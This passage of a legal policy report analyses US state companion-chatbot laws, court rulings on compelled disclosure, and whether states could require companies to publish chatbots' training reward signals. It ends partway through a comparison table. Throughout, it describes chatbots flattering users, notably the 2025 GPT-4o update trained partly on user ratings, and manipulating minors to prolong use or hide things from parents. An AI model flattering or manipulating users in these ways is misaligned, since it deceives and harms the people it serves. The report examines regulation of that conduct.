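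Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), maintained for the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, counts 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. It lists 16 state laws as enacted, and California added at least one more in September 2026. The tracker's categories of provisions include risk assessments, independent audits and transparency reporting. The category "User Engagement Optimization" covers restrictions on encouraging users to stay, such as bans on discouraging breaks, rather than rules about training objectives. Another covers the data that companies may use for further training. No category covers disclosure of what a chatbot is trained to maximize. A single bill might still require this, but the tracker would probably have a category for it if several did.

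These laws define companion chatbots differently, so some may cover ChatGPT as well as dedicated companion apps such as Replika. California's definition includes any chatbot that gives human-like responses, can sustain a relationship over several conversations and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", with exceptions such as customer service bots. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that definitions based on capability, like California's and Washington's, may also cover general assistants and tutors. Oregon's definition covers only systems designed to simulate companionship, partly by asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, so it could exclude ChatGPT.

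### What operators must report under SB 243

California's SB 243 became law in October 2025 and took effect the following January. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), operators (the companies that make companion chatbots available in the state) must send a yearly report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027. It must contain:

- the number of times the operator referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year;
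- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal ideation;
- its protocols for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicidal ideation or actions.

The office will post data from these reports online, but the number of referrals will be hard to interpret. If a company reports 40,000 referrals one year and 60,000 the next, its users may be in greater distress, its detection software may have improved, or it may have more users.

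The report may include "only the information listed", so the office cannot use it to ask about anything else. An operator describing a protocol might mention that it penalizes harmful answers about suicide during post-training. Readers would learn about that reward signal, but not whether the operator also rewards the chatbot for high ratings or long conversations.

### The provisions on rewards and audits

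Earlier versions of SB 243 went further, requiring operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from rewarding users on an unpredictable schedule, or from urging them to use it more or reply more often. These rewards are things the user receives, such as a compliment or a new picture of a virtual partner, rather than the scores used to train a model. The concern is the same as with slot machines, where unpredictable payouts keep people playing.

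Earlier versions also required regular independent third-party audits and a public summary of the results. These audits could have extended to the reward signal, because an auditor judging whether a company had taken reasonable steps against encouraging more use would have had good reason to ask whether it trained the chatbot to prolong conversations.

Both provisions were still in the bill for a hearing on 15 July 2025, according to the California Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 243* (2025). The Assembly then removed them in a single round of amendments. The Senate accepted the changes on 11 September, according to Bloomberg Law's *Children Safety Restrictions on AI Chatbots Passed in California* (2025).

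The bill's official digests do not explain the removal, but opponents had objected to both provisions, which probably contributed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, argued that the clause on rewards would not survive a First Amendment challenge, and doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify limiting what adults could use. A coalition led by TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce called the audit requirements too onerous. Dropping the two provisions together also made some sense, because without the clause on rewards, auditors would have had little to check beyond notices and suicide protocols.

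The July version would also have required operators to report how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide. This figure would have measured the chatbot's behavior more directly than the number of referrals does. The California Assembly Judiciary Committee warned that the reporting duty might raise free speech problems, and noted that the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, was interested in narrowing it.

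The committee's analysis also mentions GPT-4o's flattery and links such behavior to reinforcement learning. Legislators therefore had a description of the training problem before they removed the audits from the bill. The audits were the provision most likely to let an outsider examine that problem.

### AB 1064 and the governor's veto

In the same week, the legislature passed a stricter bill, the California Assembly's *AB 1064* (2025). It would have prohibited companies from offering children companion chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviors, such as encouraging self-harm. It also addressed optimizing a chatbot for engagement over safety.

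Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300* (2026), he supported the bill's goal but feared that such broad restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban on the use of these products by minors".

This concern is reasonable, because a company can hardly guarantee that its chatbot is incapable of giving a harmful answer. But a company chooses its training objective, so a rule against putting engagement ahead of safety could work without testing what the chatbot can do. A prosecutor would still have to find out what the company had optimized the chatbot for.

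### What Washington and Oregon prohibit

Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546, both signed in March 2026, take effect on 1 January 2027. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns companies that complying with SB 243 will not be enough, partly because the new laws add prohibitions on using manipulative engagement techniques with minors. Washington's prohibitions apply if the operator knows that a user is a minor or directs the chatbot at minors. Oregon's also apply if the operator has reason to believe that a user is a minor.

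The table lists the eight techniques in the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) and the three in the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), partly quoting the bills. The last column shows whether the wording depends on what someone designed or intended.

| State | Technique | Design or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | "Reminding or prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship" | No |
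| Washington | "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" | Yes |
| Washington | "Mimicking romantic partnership or building romantic bonds" | No |
| Washington | Simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to leave | No |
| Washington | "Outputs designed to promote isolation from family or friends" or exclusive emotional reliance on the chatbot | Yes |
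| Washington | "Encouraging minors to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults" | No |
| Washington | "Statements designed to discourage taking breaks" or to suggest that the minor must return often | Yes |
| Washington | Soliciting gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship" | No |
| Oregon | Rewards or affirmations "with the purpose of reinforcing behavior or maximizing the time" of use | Yes |
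| Oregon | Unsolicited messages of simulated distress, loneliness or abandonment when a user wants to leave | No |
| Oregon | "material misrepresentation" about the chatbot's identity, capabilities or training data | No |

Oregon's rule on misrepresentation is the only one in the table that mentions training, and it mentions training data but not the training objective. A chatbot would misrepresent its training data if it falsely told a teenager who asked that the company doesn't train on her ratings. If it falsely denied that the company trained it to keep her talking, it would be misrepresenting the training objective. A lawyer could argue that an ability to prolong conversations is a capability, though this seems a stretch. The rule also doesn't require the chatbot or the operator to disclose anything unprompted.

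Both states require operators to publish their suicide protocols and the number of crisis referrals, much as California does, but neither requires them to publish anything about training.

### Proving a violation without the reward signal

An investigator can detect most of these techniques by talking to the chatbot. For example, an official could pose as a 14-year-old, mention a secret and record whether the chatbot advises hiding it from her parents. One bad answer would not prove a violation, because both laws require only "reasonable measures" to prevent the techniques. The official would need to find out how often the chatbot gives such answers and what the operator did to prevent them.

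Conversations alone are weaker evidence when a law's wording depends on design or purpose. Suppose investigators use a child's account to show a chatbot the same mediocre poem repeatedly, and it praises the poem lavishly in 10 of 100 conversations before an update and 45 of 100 afterwards. They can prove that excessive praise became more common, but not that anyone designed the praise to foster attachment or prolong use.

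The company's internal records could support quite different conclusions. These are hypothetical examples:

| What the records show | Evidence that the praise was meant to prolong use |
|---|---|
| The reward signal included the predicted length of the conversation | Strong |
| The reward signal came from users' ratings, and managers judged the team by return visits | Moderate |
| The reward signal came from users' ratings, which the team thought would make answers more helpful | Weak |
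| The reward signal penalized flattery, but the model flattered users anyway | Very weak |

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o most resembles the third case. OpenAI said that each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, so a regulator who saw the reward signal might have concluded that the flattery was an accident. Seeing the signal would not always help the prosecution. An investigator trying to establish purpose would also want to know why the company chose the signal and which metrics it used to judge the team.

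A court could infer purpose from a pattern in the chatbot's answers. If the chatbot gave lavish praise in 60% of conversations in which a child said goodbye, and in 15% of others, the praise would very likely be connected to keeping the child there. But training could produce this pattern without anyone at the company planning it. Nobody writes a trained chatbot's individual answers, so it is unclear whose design counts. A court could decide that an answer is "designed to" prolong use if the training rewarded longer use, and the reward signal would then be the best available evidence.

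Private lawsuits may bring out some of this evidence. Users in Oregon who suffer an injury can claim the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. In Washington, a violation counts as an unfair or deceptive act, and a court can increase damages to up to three times the loss, capped at $25,000, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*. A court can order a company to hand over internal records during a case, but the plaintiff must first make a plausible claim about purpose without seeing those records, which may stay confidential afterwards.

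A legislature can reduce the need for such evidence by prohibiting the behavior regardless of its purpose. California did this in 2026 by requiring reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" in conversations with children. An investigator with the 100 poem conversations could argue that the praise was excessive without showing why the chatbot gave it.

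### Risk assessments and audits under Adam's Law

This rule is part of SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). OpenAI supported the law. SB 1119 probably covers ChatGPT, because it uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot and Lecher names OpenAI among the companies that could face liability.

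Most of the law's requirements take effect on 1 July 2027. By default, children will be able to chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. The limits reduce what a company can gain by optimizing its chatbot for long conversations, even if regulators don't know whether it does so.

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that allows children to use it must assess the risks to them. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), the assessment must relate to the chatbot's "design, configuration, and operation", a phrase broad enough to include training. The required contents are much narrower and include no item on reward signals or training objectives. The operator must summarize the results of its evaluations of each harm the law covers, such as severe psychological harm, and describe its methods at a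 high level. It must also cite the public benchmarks it consulted, describe any other tests and list the outside experts who helped develop them.

An operator could therefore report that its chatbot passed eight tests for harmful advice without disclosing that it trained the chatbot on children's thumbs-up ratings. Good tests might be enough to protect children, but knowing what the training rewarded would help an assessor decide what to test. For example, testing for flattery is more important for a chatbot trained on ratings than for a chatbot trained only on doctors' judgements.

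Several documents under the law could still contain something about training:

| Document | Who receives it | What it might reveal about training |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The operator keeps it, and an auditor can see it if necessary for the audit | Nothing that the law specifically requires |
| Child safety policy | The public | A general description of measures against flattery and other prohibited behavior |
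| Full audit report | The operator, and the Attorney General for cause | Safeguards and the tests of whether they work |
| Audit summaries | The Attorney General, with a high-level version for the public | The auditor's findings about those safeguards |

The child safety policy is the most promising of these for the public because it must describe how operators prevent excessive flattery. A company might write that it rewards honest feedback in training and tests for flattery before each release. Both statements could be true even if user ratings made up 40% of the training reward. The policy covers safeguards, so a company can leave out the training signals that made them necessary.

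Auditors can obtain "all documentation reasonably necessary" for their work. If a company prevents flattery by filtering finished answers, an auditor can test the filter without seeing the reward signals. But if the company relies on a penalty for flattery in post-training, the auditor can hardly assess this safeguard without examining the penalty and its weight.

The first audit is due in January 2029 or at the chatbot's public release, whichever is later, and audits are then due every two years. Operators with yearly revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, and this exemption probably covers many companies that specialize in companion chatbots. Even when the Attorney General obtains a full report, the operator can redact trade secrets, which could include the weight of each reward signal if it meets the state's legal definition.

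The reward signal could still affect the penalty in court. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, or $50 million and $150 million if 10,000 children were affected. A record showing that the company had knowingly rewarded flattery would help prosecutors prove intent.

### The three GPT-4o facts under Adam's Law

If Adam's Law had been fully in force in April 2025, that month's update to GPT-4o would probably have been a substantial modification, which the law defines to include an update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". OpenAI would then have had to assess the risks to children before launching it.

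The company would not have had to disclose in the assessment that user ratings entered the reward or how much they counted. It might also have left out the A/B test, because that test did not evaluate harm. The duty to take reasonable measures against flattery might have led the company to add the sycophancy test it lacked, so the law could have helped prevent the problem even if the company disclosed none of these three facts.

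An audit before the launch would have been unlikely. The law requires an extra audit only if the operator's own assessment shows an increased risk to children, and OpenAI believed its changes were improvements.

### What happened to the public report and the other bills

Earlier versions of SB 1119 would have made more information available to outsiders. The March 2026 version, described in the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1119* (2026), would have required risk assessments and audits every year, with every audit report going to the Attorney General. Qualified researchers could have obtained anonymized, aggregated data from the audits. The Attorney General would have published an annual report summarizing each audit and giving trends and compliance rates.

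The public report was still in the bill in May, when the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1119* (2026) warned that it would bring "major costs annually". Legislators removed it before the final vote. A later amendment replaced automatic submission of full audit reports with submission of summaries, and let the Attorney General request a full report only for cause. The digests give no reasons for these changes. Cost may explain why legislators removed the public report, but operators pay for the audits, so it does not explain why the Attorney General should receive less information from them.

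The report dropped from the final law would probably not have disclosed reward signals, because the audits covered child safety duties. But it would have let readers compare companies in one place, and an Attorney General who noticed that several chatbots had become more flattering could have asked why. Under the final law, each operator instead publishes its own high-level summary.

The committee also quoted a 2026 study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues, who argue that companies have had little incentive to reduce sycophancy because users prefer it and it drives engagement. This is a good reason to ask companies whether they reward user approval, but neither the March version's summary nor the final law includes that question.

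AB 2023, the companion bill in the Assembly, contained similar duties. An earlier version, recorded in CalMatters' *AB 2023*, required independent audits and yearly assessments of the risks from a chatbot's design, configuration and operation, including the likelihood of harm to children. Buffy Wicks, who wrote AB 2023, later joined Padilla and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, as an author of SB 1119. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. AB 2023 does not appear to have become law separately.

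Padilla's office says SB 1119's rules on harmful answers, including excessive praise, build on AB 1064. The new law restricts much of the behavior that training for engagement might produce, such as discouraging users from taking breaks, but has no rule about the training objective.

New York's legislature also passed a chatbot bill in 2026, S 9051, sponsored by Senator Kristen Gonzalez. Gluck and Fryc list it as awaiting the governor's decision. It is unclear whether the bill has since become law or whether it would require any description of training objectives.

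## Constitutional and federal limits on state disclosure laws

A state law that expressly required companies to publish their chatbots' reward signals could still fail in federal court. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, including speech by companies. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and the Supreme Court has recognized that trade secrets can be property. Companies have used such arguments against California's law on training data and Minnesota's law on feed ranking.

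### The tests for forced disclosure

How much a state must do to justify a disclosure law depends on the kind of speech the law compels. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use:

| Test | When it applies | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most speech that the government compels | The law is "narrowly tailored to serve compelling state interests" | The law fails |
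| Intermediate scrutiny, or *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech, such as advertising | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | Either side can win |
| *Zauderer* | "Purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures in commercial speech | The duty reasonably relates to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome | The law survives |

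The most lenient test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no fee if they lost. The Court let the state require such advertisements to mention that losing clients might still have to pay court costs, because this was a plain fact and omitting it could have misled people.

Courts disagree about how far the *Zauderer* test extends beyond advertising, and about what counts as uncontroversial. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centers, because the notices concerned abortion. The following year the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied it to a city's notice about radiation from mobile phones. But courts have since struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods.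 They found the warnings controversial because scientists disagreed about the risk.

A disclosure that does not count as commercial speech faces strict scrutiny. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated content in categories chosen by the state, such as hate speech and misinformation. But the judges suggested that a state could require companies to publish their "existing content moderating policies". In another case, the court blocked a law that made online services report the risks their products posed to children, because it required them to give opinions on harmful content. The risk assessments in Adam's Law could face a similar objection, although they concern a company's own chatbot rather than other people's posts.

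On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit gave a clearer indication of which disclosures states can require, in a challenge to two California climate laws. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the court treated reports of a company's own emissions, including those from the energy it buys, as commercial speech that likely passes intermediate scrutiny, noting that companies did not have to "attribute culpability" or "assign moral significance" to these emissions. Reports on suppliers' and customers' emissions likely failed strict scrutiny because they concerned other people's conduct. Reports on climate-related financial risk likely failed it too. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that these would have required companies to predict future laws and lawsuits and make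 value judgements about how climate change should affect their plans. The panel was divided and the ruling is preliminary, so it may change.

The climate case also indicates what evidence states need. The judges credited studies finding that mandatory reporting reduced companies' own emissions by about 7% to 8%. They rejected California's claim that the law also prevented misleading speech, because the record did not show that companies routinely misled people when discussing climate change. A state defending a duty to disclose reward signals would probably need more than the GPT-4o episode to show that chatbot companies routinely mislead users. It could more easily show that users lack information about what they are choosing.

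### Whether ranking is a company's own speech

Disclosure laws are harder to defend when they make a company explain its editorial choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited platforms' freedom to remove or demote posts. The majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it applies its content standards to its main feed, much as a newspaper does when it decides what to print. But the Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether the laws were constitutional, and it did not address feeds that "respond solely to how users act online".

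*Moody* also addressed disclosure, since both state laws required platforms to explain why they had removed a post. Citing *Zauderer*, the Court told the lower courts to ask whether these requirements would unduly burden expression. This suggests that *Zauderer*'s lighter test can apply outside advertising, though the Court did not discuss the point at length.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) addressed a challenge to SB 976, a California law that forbids services from giving children personalized feeds without a parent's consent. Meta, TikTok and Google argued that the law restricted their speech, partly because their employees decide what the algorithms should maximize, such as engagement.

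On 5 August, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law. He reasoned that the companies' message amounted to "we think you will find this content interesting", and that a prediction from the user's own data determined which content to show. A user gets cat videos because she has watched them before, regardless of the company managers' opinion of them. A rule against hate speech is different because people at the company wrote it and it expresses a judgement about what is bad. Davila also found that the companies had not shown that setting an engagement objective was expressive in itself.

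The companies disclosed some of what they optimize for when defending their feeds. A YouTube executive told the court that its recommender system is "optimized for long-term user satisfaction". A declaration filed for Meta listed predictions of likes, comments and completed videos. Neither statement gives weights, but Meta's is more specific than TikTok's list of user interactions under the Digital Services Act.

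Davila's reasoning gives only limited help to states that want companies to disclose such objectives. It is one trial judge's early view, and SB 976's feed rules restrict what companies do rather than making them speak. The same court had earlier blocked the law's disclosure clause, which required services to publish how many children used them. So even if a company's choice is not expressive, requiring the company to publish facts about it can still raise a First Amendment problem.

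### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013's duty to publish a summary of training data took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint as calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argued that its datasets were valuable because they were secret, that forcing it to describe them took its property without compensation, and that the law compelled it to speak.

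In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement against the company while the case continued. He found that xAI's trade-secret argument relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The company had not proved that it had unique datasets or proprietary processes that disclosure would destroy, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*. Bernal added that xAI could sue for compensation if the law did take its property.

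Bernal concluded that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models. xAI had cited a legislative analysis to argue that the law was really about political bias in AI. Bernal answered that the remarks about bias came from a supporter's testimony, and that the law does not require companies to report on bias or steer what their models say.

California's victory was limited. Bernal leaned toward calling the disclosures factual and uncontroversial, but declined to use the *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has applied it only to misleading advertising. Under the intermediate test, he thought it was too early to decide whether the law required more disclosure than necessary. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on its speech claim.

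xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The company had already set out its theory in a brief to the Supreme Court in another case, the *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (Burnham, Mehes, Nickas and colleagues, 2026). It argues that commercial speech "does no more than propose a commercial transaction", as an advertisement does, and that *Zauderer* covers only corrections to misleading advertisements. A company that has not advertised anything is simply silent, on this view, and a law that makes it talk must pass strict scrutiny. Otherwise, the brief warns, states could make Rolex explain how it chooses who may buy its most coveted watches.

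This theory would protect reward signals at least as well as datasets, since the brief claims a right not to speak about the whole "AI training process". Sokhansanj notes that the same logic could also threaten financial, environmental, and health and safety disclosure rules, which may make judges reluctant to accept it. The brief does not address *Moody*, in which the Supreme Court cited *Zauderer* for duties unrelated to advertising.

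California replied that the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Several groups filed briefs on its side:

- Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares the summaries to ingredient labels. A summary of its brief in S.T.O.P.'s *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) adds that xAI has already complied without apparent harm to its business, and is free to publish any context it likes.
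- Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief arguing for a relaxed test whenever a law promotes the flow of accurate information about a product.
- The Center for AI and Digital Policy and a group of AI researchers argue that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its training data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

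The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The court's recent rulings favor California on whether the summaries are commercial speech. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), a case about an Oregon law on drug pricing, it classified "product-specific economic information" about prescription drugs as commercial speech. Training data is also specific to a product, though it is less obviously economic than a price.

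The Supreme Court could still change the rules, because the drug makers have asked it to review *Stolfi*, the case in which xAI filed its brief. *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions* (Scherer, 2026) reports that the Court invited the federal government to give its opinion in June 2026. If the Court takes the case and narrows commercial speech to advertising, AB 2013 and any state duty to publish reward signals would be at serious risk of being struck down.

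### NetChoice's challenge to Minnesota's ranking law

In June 2025, NetChoice sued to challenge Minnesota's requirements that platforms explain their ranking and publish experiment results. The trade group compares platforms' algorithms to the editorial decisions of traditional media and argues that Minnesota cannot make companies reveal how they reach such decisions. In its complaint, quoted in MLex's *Litigation over the Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act*, NetChoice says the law "weaponizes transparency to compel speech". The group also argues that several provisions are too vague to follow.

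Attorney General Keith Ellison responded in The Minnesota Star Tribune that companies had tested "powerful and addictive new algorithms" on Minnesotans "effectively in secret". According to MediaPost, his office told the court that it would not enforce the law against NetChoice's members until Judge Nancy Brasel ruled on the request for an injunction. She does not appear to have ruled yet.

The duties in the Minnesota law differ enough that a judge could uphold some and block others, as the Ninth Circuit did with the climate laws. The number of notifications a platform sends at night is a fact about its own operations, much like its emissions. Its assessment of the quality of posts is closer to content moderation, which *Moody* treats as expression. A platform without a quality standard would have to invent one, and that requirement would be much harder to defend than a requirement to publish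 an existing standard. Minnesota is outside the Ninth Circuit, so Judge Brasel does not have to follow *X Corp.* or the climate ruling.

NetChoice's best argument may be that the Minnesota law is an indirect way to pressure platforms. The law requires disclosures specifically about quality and users' expressed preferences, which suggests that legislators want platforms to give those more weight. AB 2013 doesn't similarly indicate which training data a company should use. Still, nearly every disclosure law is meant to influence someone. If that alone made a law unconstitutional, California's emissions reporting requirement could hardly have survived, since the state openly intended it to reduce emissions.

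### Whether a reward signal is a fact or an editorial choice

Suppose a state required a chatbot's developer to publish this sentence: "User ratings made up 20% of the reward used to train this version."

The state could argue that the sentence is factual, since an engineer could check it against the training records. It describes the developer's own operations and does not require the company to admit that ratings cause flattery or that flattery is bad. It would also help people choose between products, which was Judge Bernal's reason for calling AB 2013's summaries commercial. If the developer objected that choosing a reward is an editorial act, the state could borrow Judge Davila's reasoning and argue that a company that rewards thumbs-up ratings trains its model to give users whatever they approve of, and that the users decide what that is.

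The developer has a serious reply, because it has a better claim to be the speaker than a feed's operator does. A feed orders other people's posts, while a chatbot writes its own answers, so post-training starts to look like an editor's instructions to reporters. Most people would be alarmed if a state made a newspaper publish how heavily its editors weigh reader surveys against accuracy, even though the disclosure would be a number. xAI's brief quotes the Supreme Court's statement that the right to stay silent covers "statements of fact the speaker would rather avoid".

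A state can also send a message by choosing which fact companies must disclose. Since the GPT-4o episode, some readers would take "20% user ratings" as a warning that the chatbot flatters people. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may already be more cautious about disclosures that imply a product is harmful than about those that explain how it works. A Minnesota case will also test disclosures that imply harm. NetChoice sued in April 2026 to block the state's mental health warning labels on social media, according to Law360's *NetChoice v. Ellison* (2025).

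The state seems to have the better case for requiring the bare sentence. The company does not have to state any conclusion that readers may draw from the 20%, and it can add that it also penalizes flattery. Even if choosing rewards is an editorial act, the judges in *X Corp.* thought a state could require companies to publish their existing moderation policies. It is hard to see why the makeup of a reward should get more protection than a policy on removing posts.

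This argument gets weaker for rewards that express the company's own views. In an earlier appeal over SB 976, the Ninth Circuit described a spectrum of feeds, from those that express "a platform's unique message to the world" to those that reflect users' preferences back to them. Reward signals vary in a similar way. A reward for thumbs-up ratings mostly reflects users, whereas a reward for following the company's written rules on how to discuss abortion expresses the company's judgement on a contested subject. A duty to describe the second reward in detail, under headings chosen by the state, would look a lot like the law in *X Corp.*

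The table applies the Ninth Circuit's rulings to the three GPT-4o facts and two further disclosures. The last column is a forecast because no court has ruled on a duty to disclose reward signals.

| What a state might require | Closest comparison | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Whether user ratings entered the reward | A company's own emissions | Intermediate scrutiny or *Zauderer* |
| How much the ratings counted | A company's own emissions | The same, with a stronger trade-secret claim |
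| The results of experiments on users | A company's own emissions | The same, if the state asks only for results |
| The instructions given to raters | Existing moderation policies | Uncertain, especially on political subjects |
| An opinion on whether the reward harms users | Climate-risk reports | Strict scrutiny |

The legal limit in the last row has a real downside, because the engineers' honest opinion might be the most useful thing a company could publish. For example, OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update before its launch, but a state could more safely require the test results than the company's interpretation of them.

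### The trade-secret claim

Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle to publishing weights than to naming reward signals. Information is ordinarily a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Sokhansanj explains that whether forced publication is a taking depends on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality under the laws in force when it developed the information. AB 2013 applies to models released before its enactment, which could help xAI. A company that chose its reward after a disclosure law passed would have a weaker takings claim.

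OpenAI and Anthropic posted general AB 2013 summaries without apparent difficulty. If California accepts summaries that general, xAI will struggle to show that compliance would reveal any of its secrets. A company would find it even harder to claim that merely using user ratings is a secret, since OpenAI announced its own use of them in 2025. SpaceXAI itself has disclosed that it trained Grok 4.5 on human and synthetic reward signals.

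An exact weight is more plausibly a trade secret, but the developer would have to prove with specifics that rivals would find it valuable, since general claims about the industry did not persuade Judge Bernal.

The best precedent for such a developer may be *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), which xAI's brief cites. A federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the additives in each brand of cigarette, in order of weight. The court considered this a taking of the companies' trade secrets. A list of reward signals in order of importance is rather similar, so developers can also use the ingredient labels that California's supporters like to mention to argue against them.

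The Ninth Circuit was less sympathetic to the drug makers in *Stolfi*. According to xAI's brief, it held that companies in a "highly regulated" industry could not reasonably expect to keep such secrets from disclosure. Few people would call chatbots as heavily regulated as medicines, so a state might not be able to rely on that reasoning. The Supreme Court may decide whether the reasoning is sound, because the drug makers' petition challenges it in its second question, according to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day*.

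A state can reduce the risk by letting companies redact trade secrets, as California does in SB 53, its law on safety disclosures by developers of the most advanced models. Sokhansanj calls such provisions a "safety valve" but accepts that they may undercut transparency. The loss of transparency could be large for reward signals, because a company might publish the names of its signals and redact every weight. For a model like GPT-4o, the public would then know which signals were used in training but not how much each one counted.

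### Federal override

Congress can preempt, or override, state disclosure laws by passing a law of its own, but a president cannot do this by order alone. President Trump's executive order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, therefore directs the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also tells the Secretary of Commerce to identify burdensome state laws, including any that may compel AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. AB 2013 is an obvious candidate for that review, and a law on reward signals would be another.

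The order also directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The commission probably lacks this power, since Congress created it to regulate communications such as broadcasting and telephone service. The order calls for a legislative proposal as well, which would preempt state AI laws but exempt child safety protections. Adam's Law and similar rules on companion chatbots would have a good claim to the exemption, but AB 2013 would not.

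The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but private parties brought the main cases on disclosure. xAI sued California in *xAI v. Bonta* before the task force existed, and in April 2026 it also sued to block Colorado's AI Act (Simpson, 2026). For now, companies' lawsuits threaten state disclosure duties more immediately than the order does.

A bipartisan group in the U.S. House of Representatives has introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules for high-impact models. The rules would cover the sources of training data, how developers train the models, and whether the models collect user data. The training requirement could include reward signals if the commission read it broadly.

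The effect of any such law on the states would depend on its preemption clause. If Congress set a minimum, California could keep AB 2013 and a state could add a duty to publish weights. If Congress barred states from regulating AI transparency, companies would have to disclose only what federal rules required, and a vague federal summary could replace a more specific state one. Without a preemption clause, state duties would generally remain in force unless they conflicted with federal ones. A conflict is unlikely when a company can publish both documents.

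Even if Congress does nothing, the Constitution restricts state laws that unduly burden trade between states, and the business groups in the climate case raised this claim too. Minnesota's law is more vulnerable to the claim than California's, because Minnesota's requires usage statistics on account holders everywhere. A duty to describe the reward behind a chatbot that a state's residents use would be easier to defend, although in practice the company would be describing the same model it offers to everyone else. A federal law would avoid this problem but would still have to pass the First Amendment tests, which also bind Congress.

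## How the laws compare, and what wording would reach chatbot reward signals

The table shows what OpenAI would have had to disclose about the GPT-4o update under each law or bill if it had been in force in April 2025 and ChatGPT had already been a designated service. In the last column, "signal" means the fact that user ratings were part of the reward, "weight" means how much they counted, and "results" means what the experiments on users showed.

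| Law or bill | Covers chatbots? | What it asks for | Who receives it | GPT-4o facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Probably not their answers | Main parameters of recommendations | Users | None |
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | ChatGPT, at least for search | Assessment of systemic risks | The Commission, and the public after redaction | None for certain |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40(3) | ChatGPT, at least for search | Design, logic, functioning and testing | Regulators, on request | All three, if an official asked |
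| Digital Services Act, Article 40(4) | ChatGPT, at least for search | Data for research on systemic risks | Vetted researchers | Signal and results, perhaps a range for the weight |
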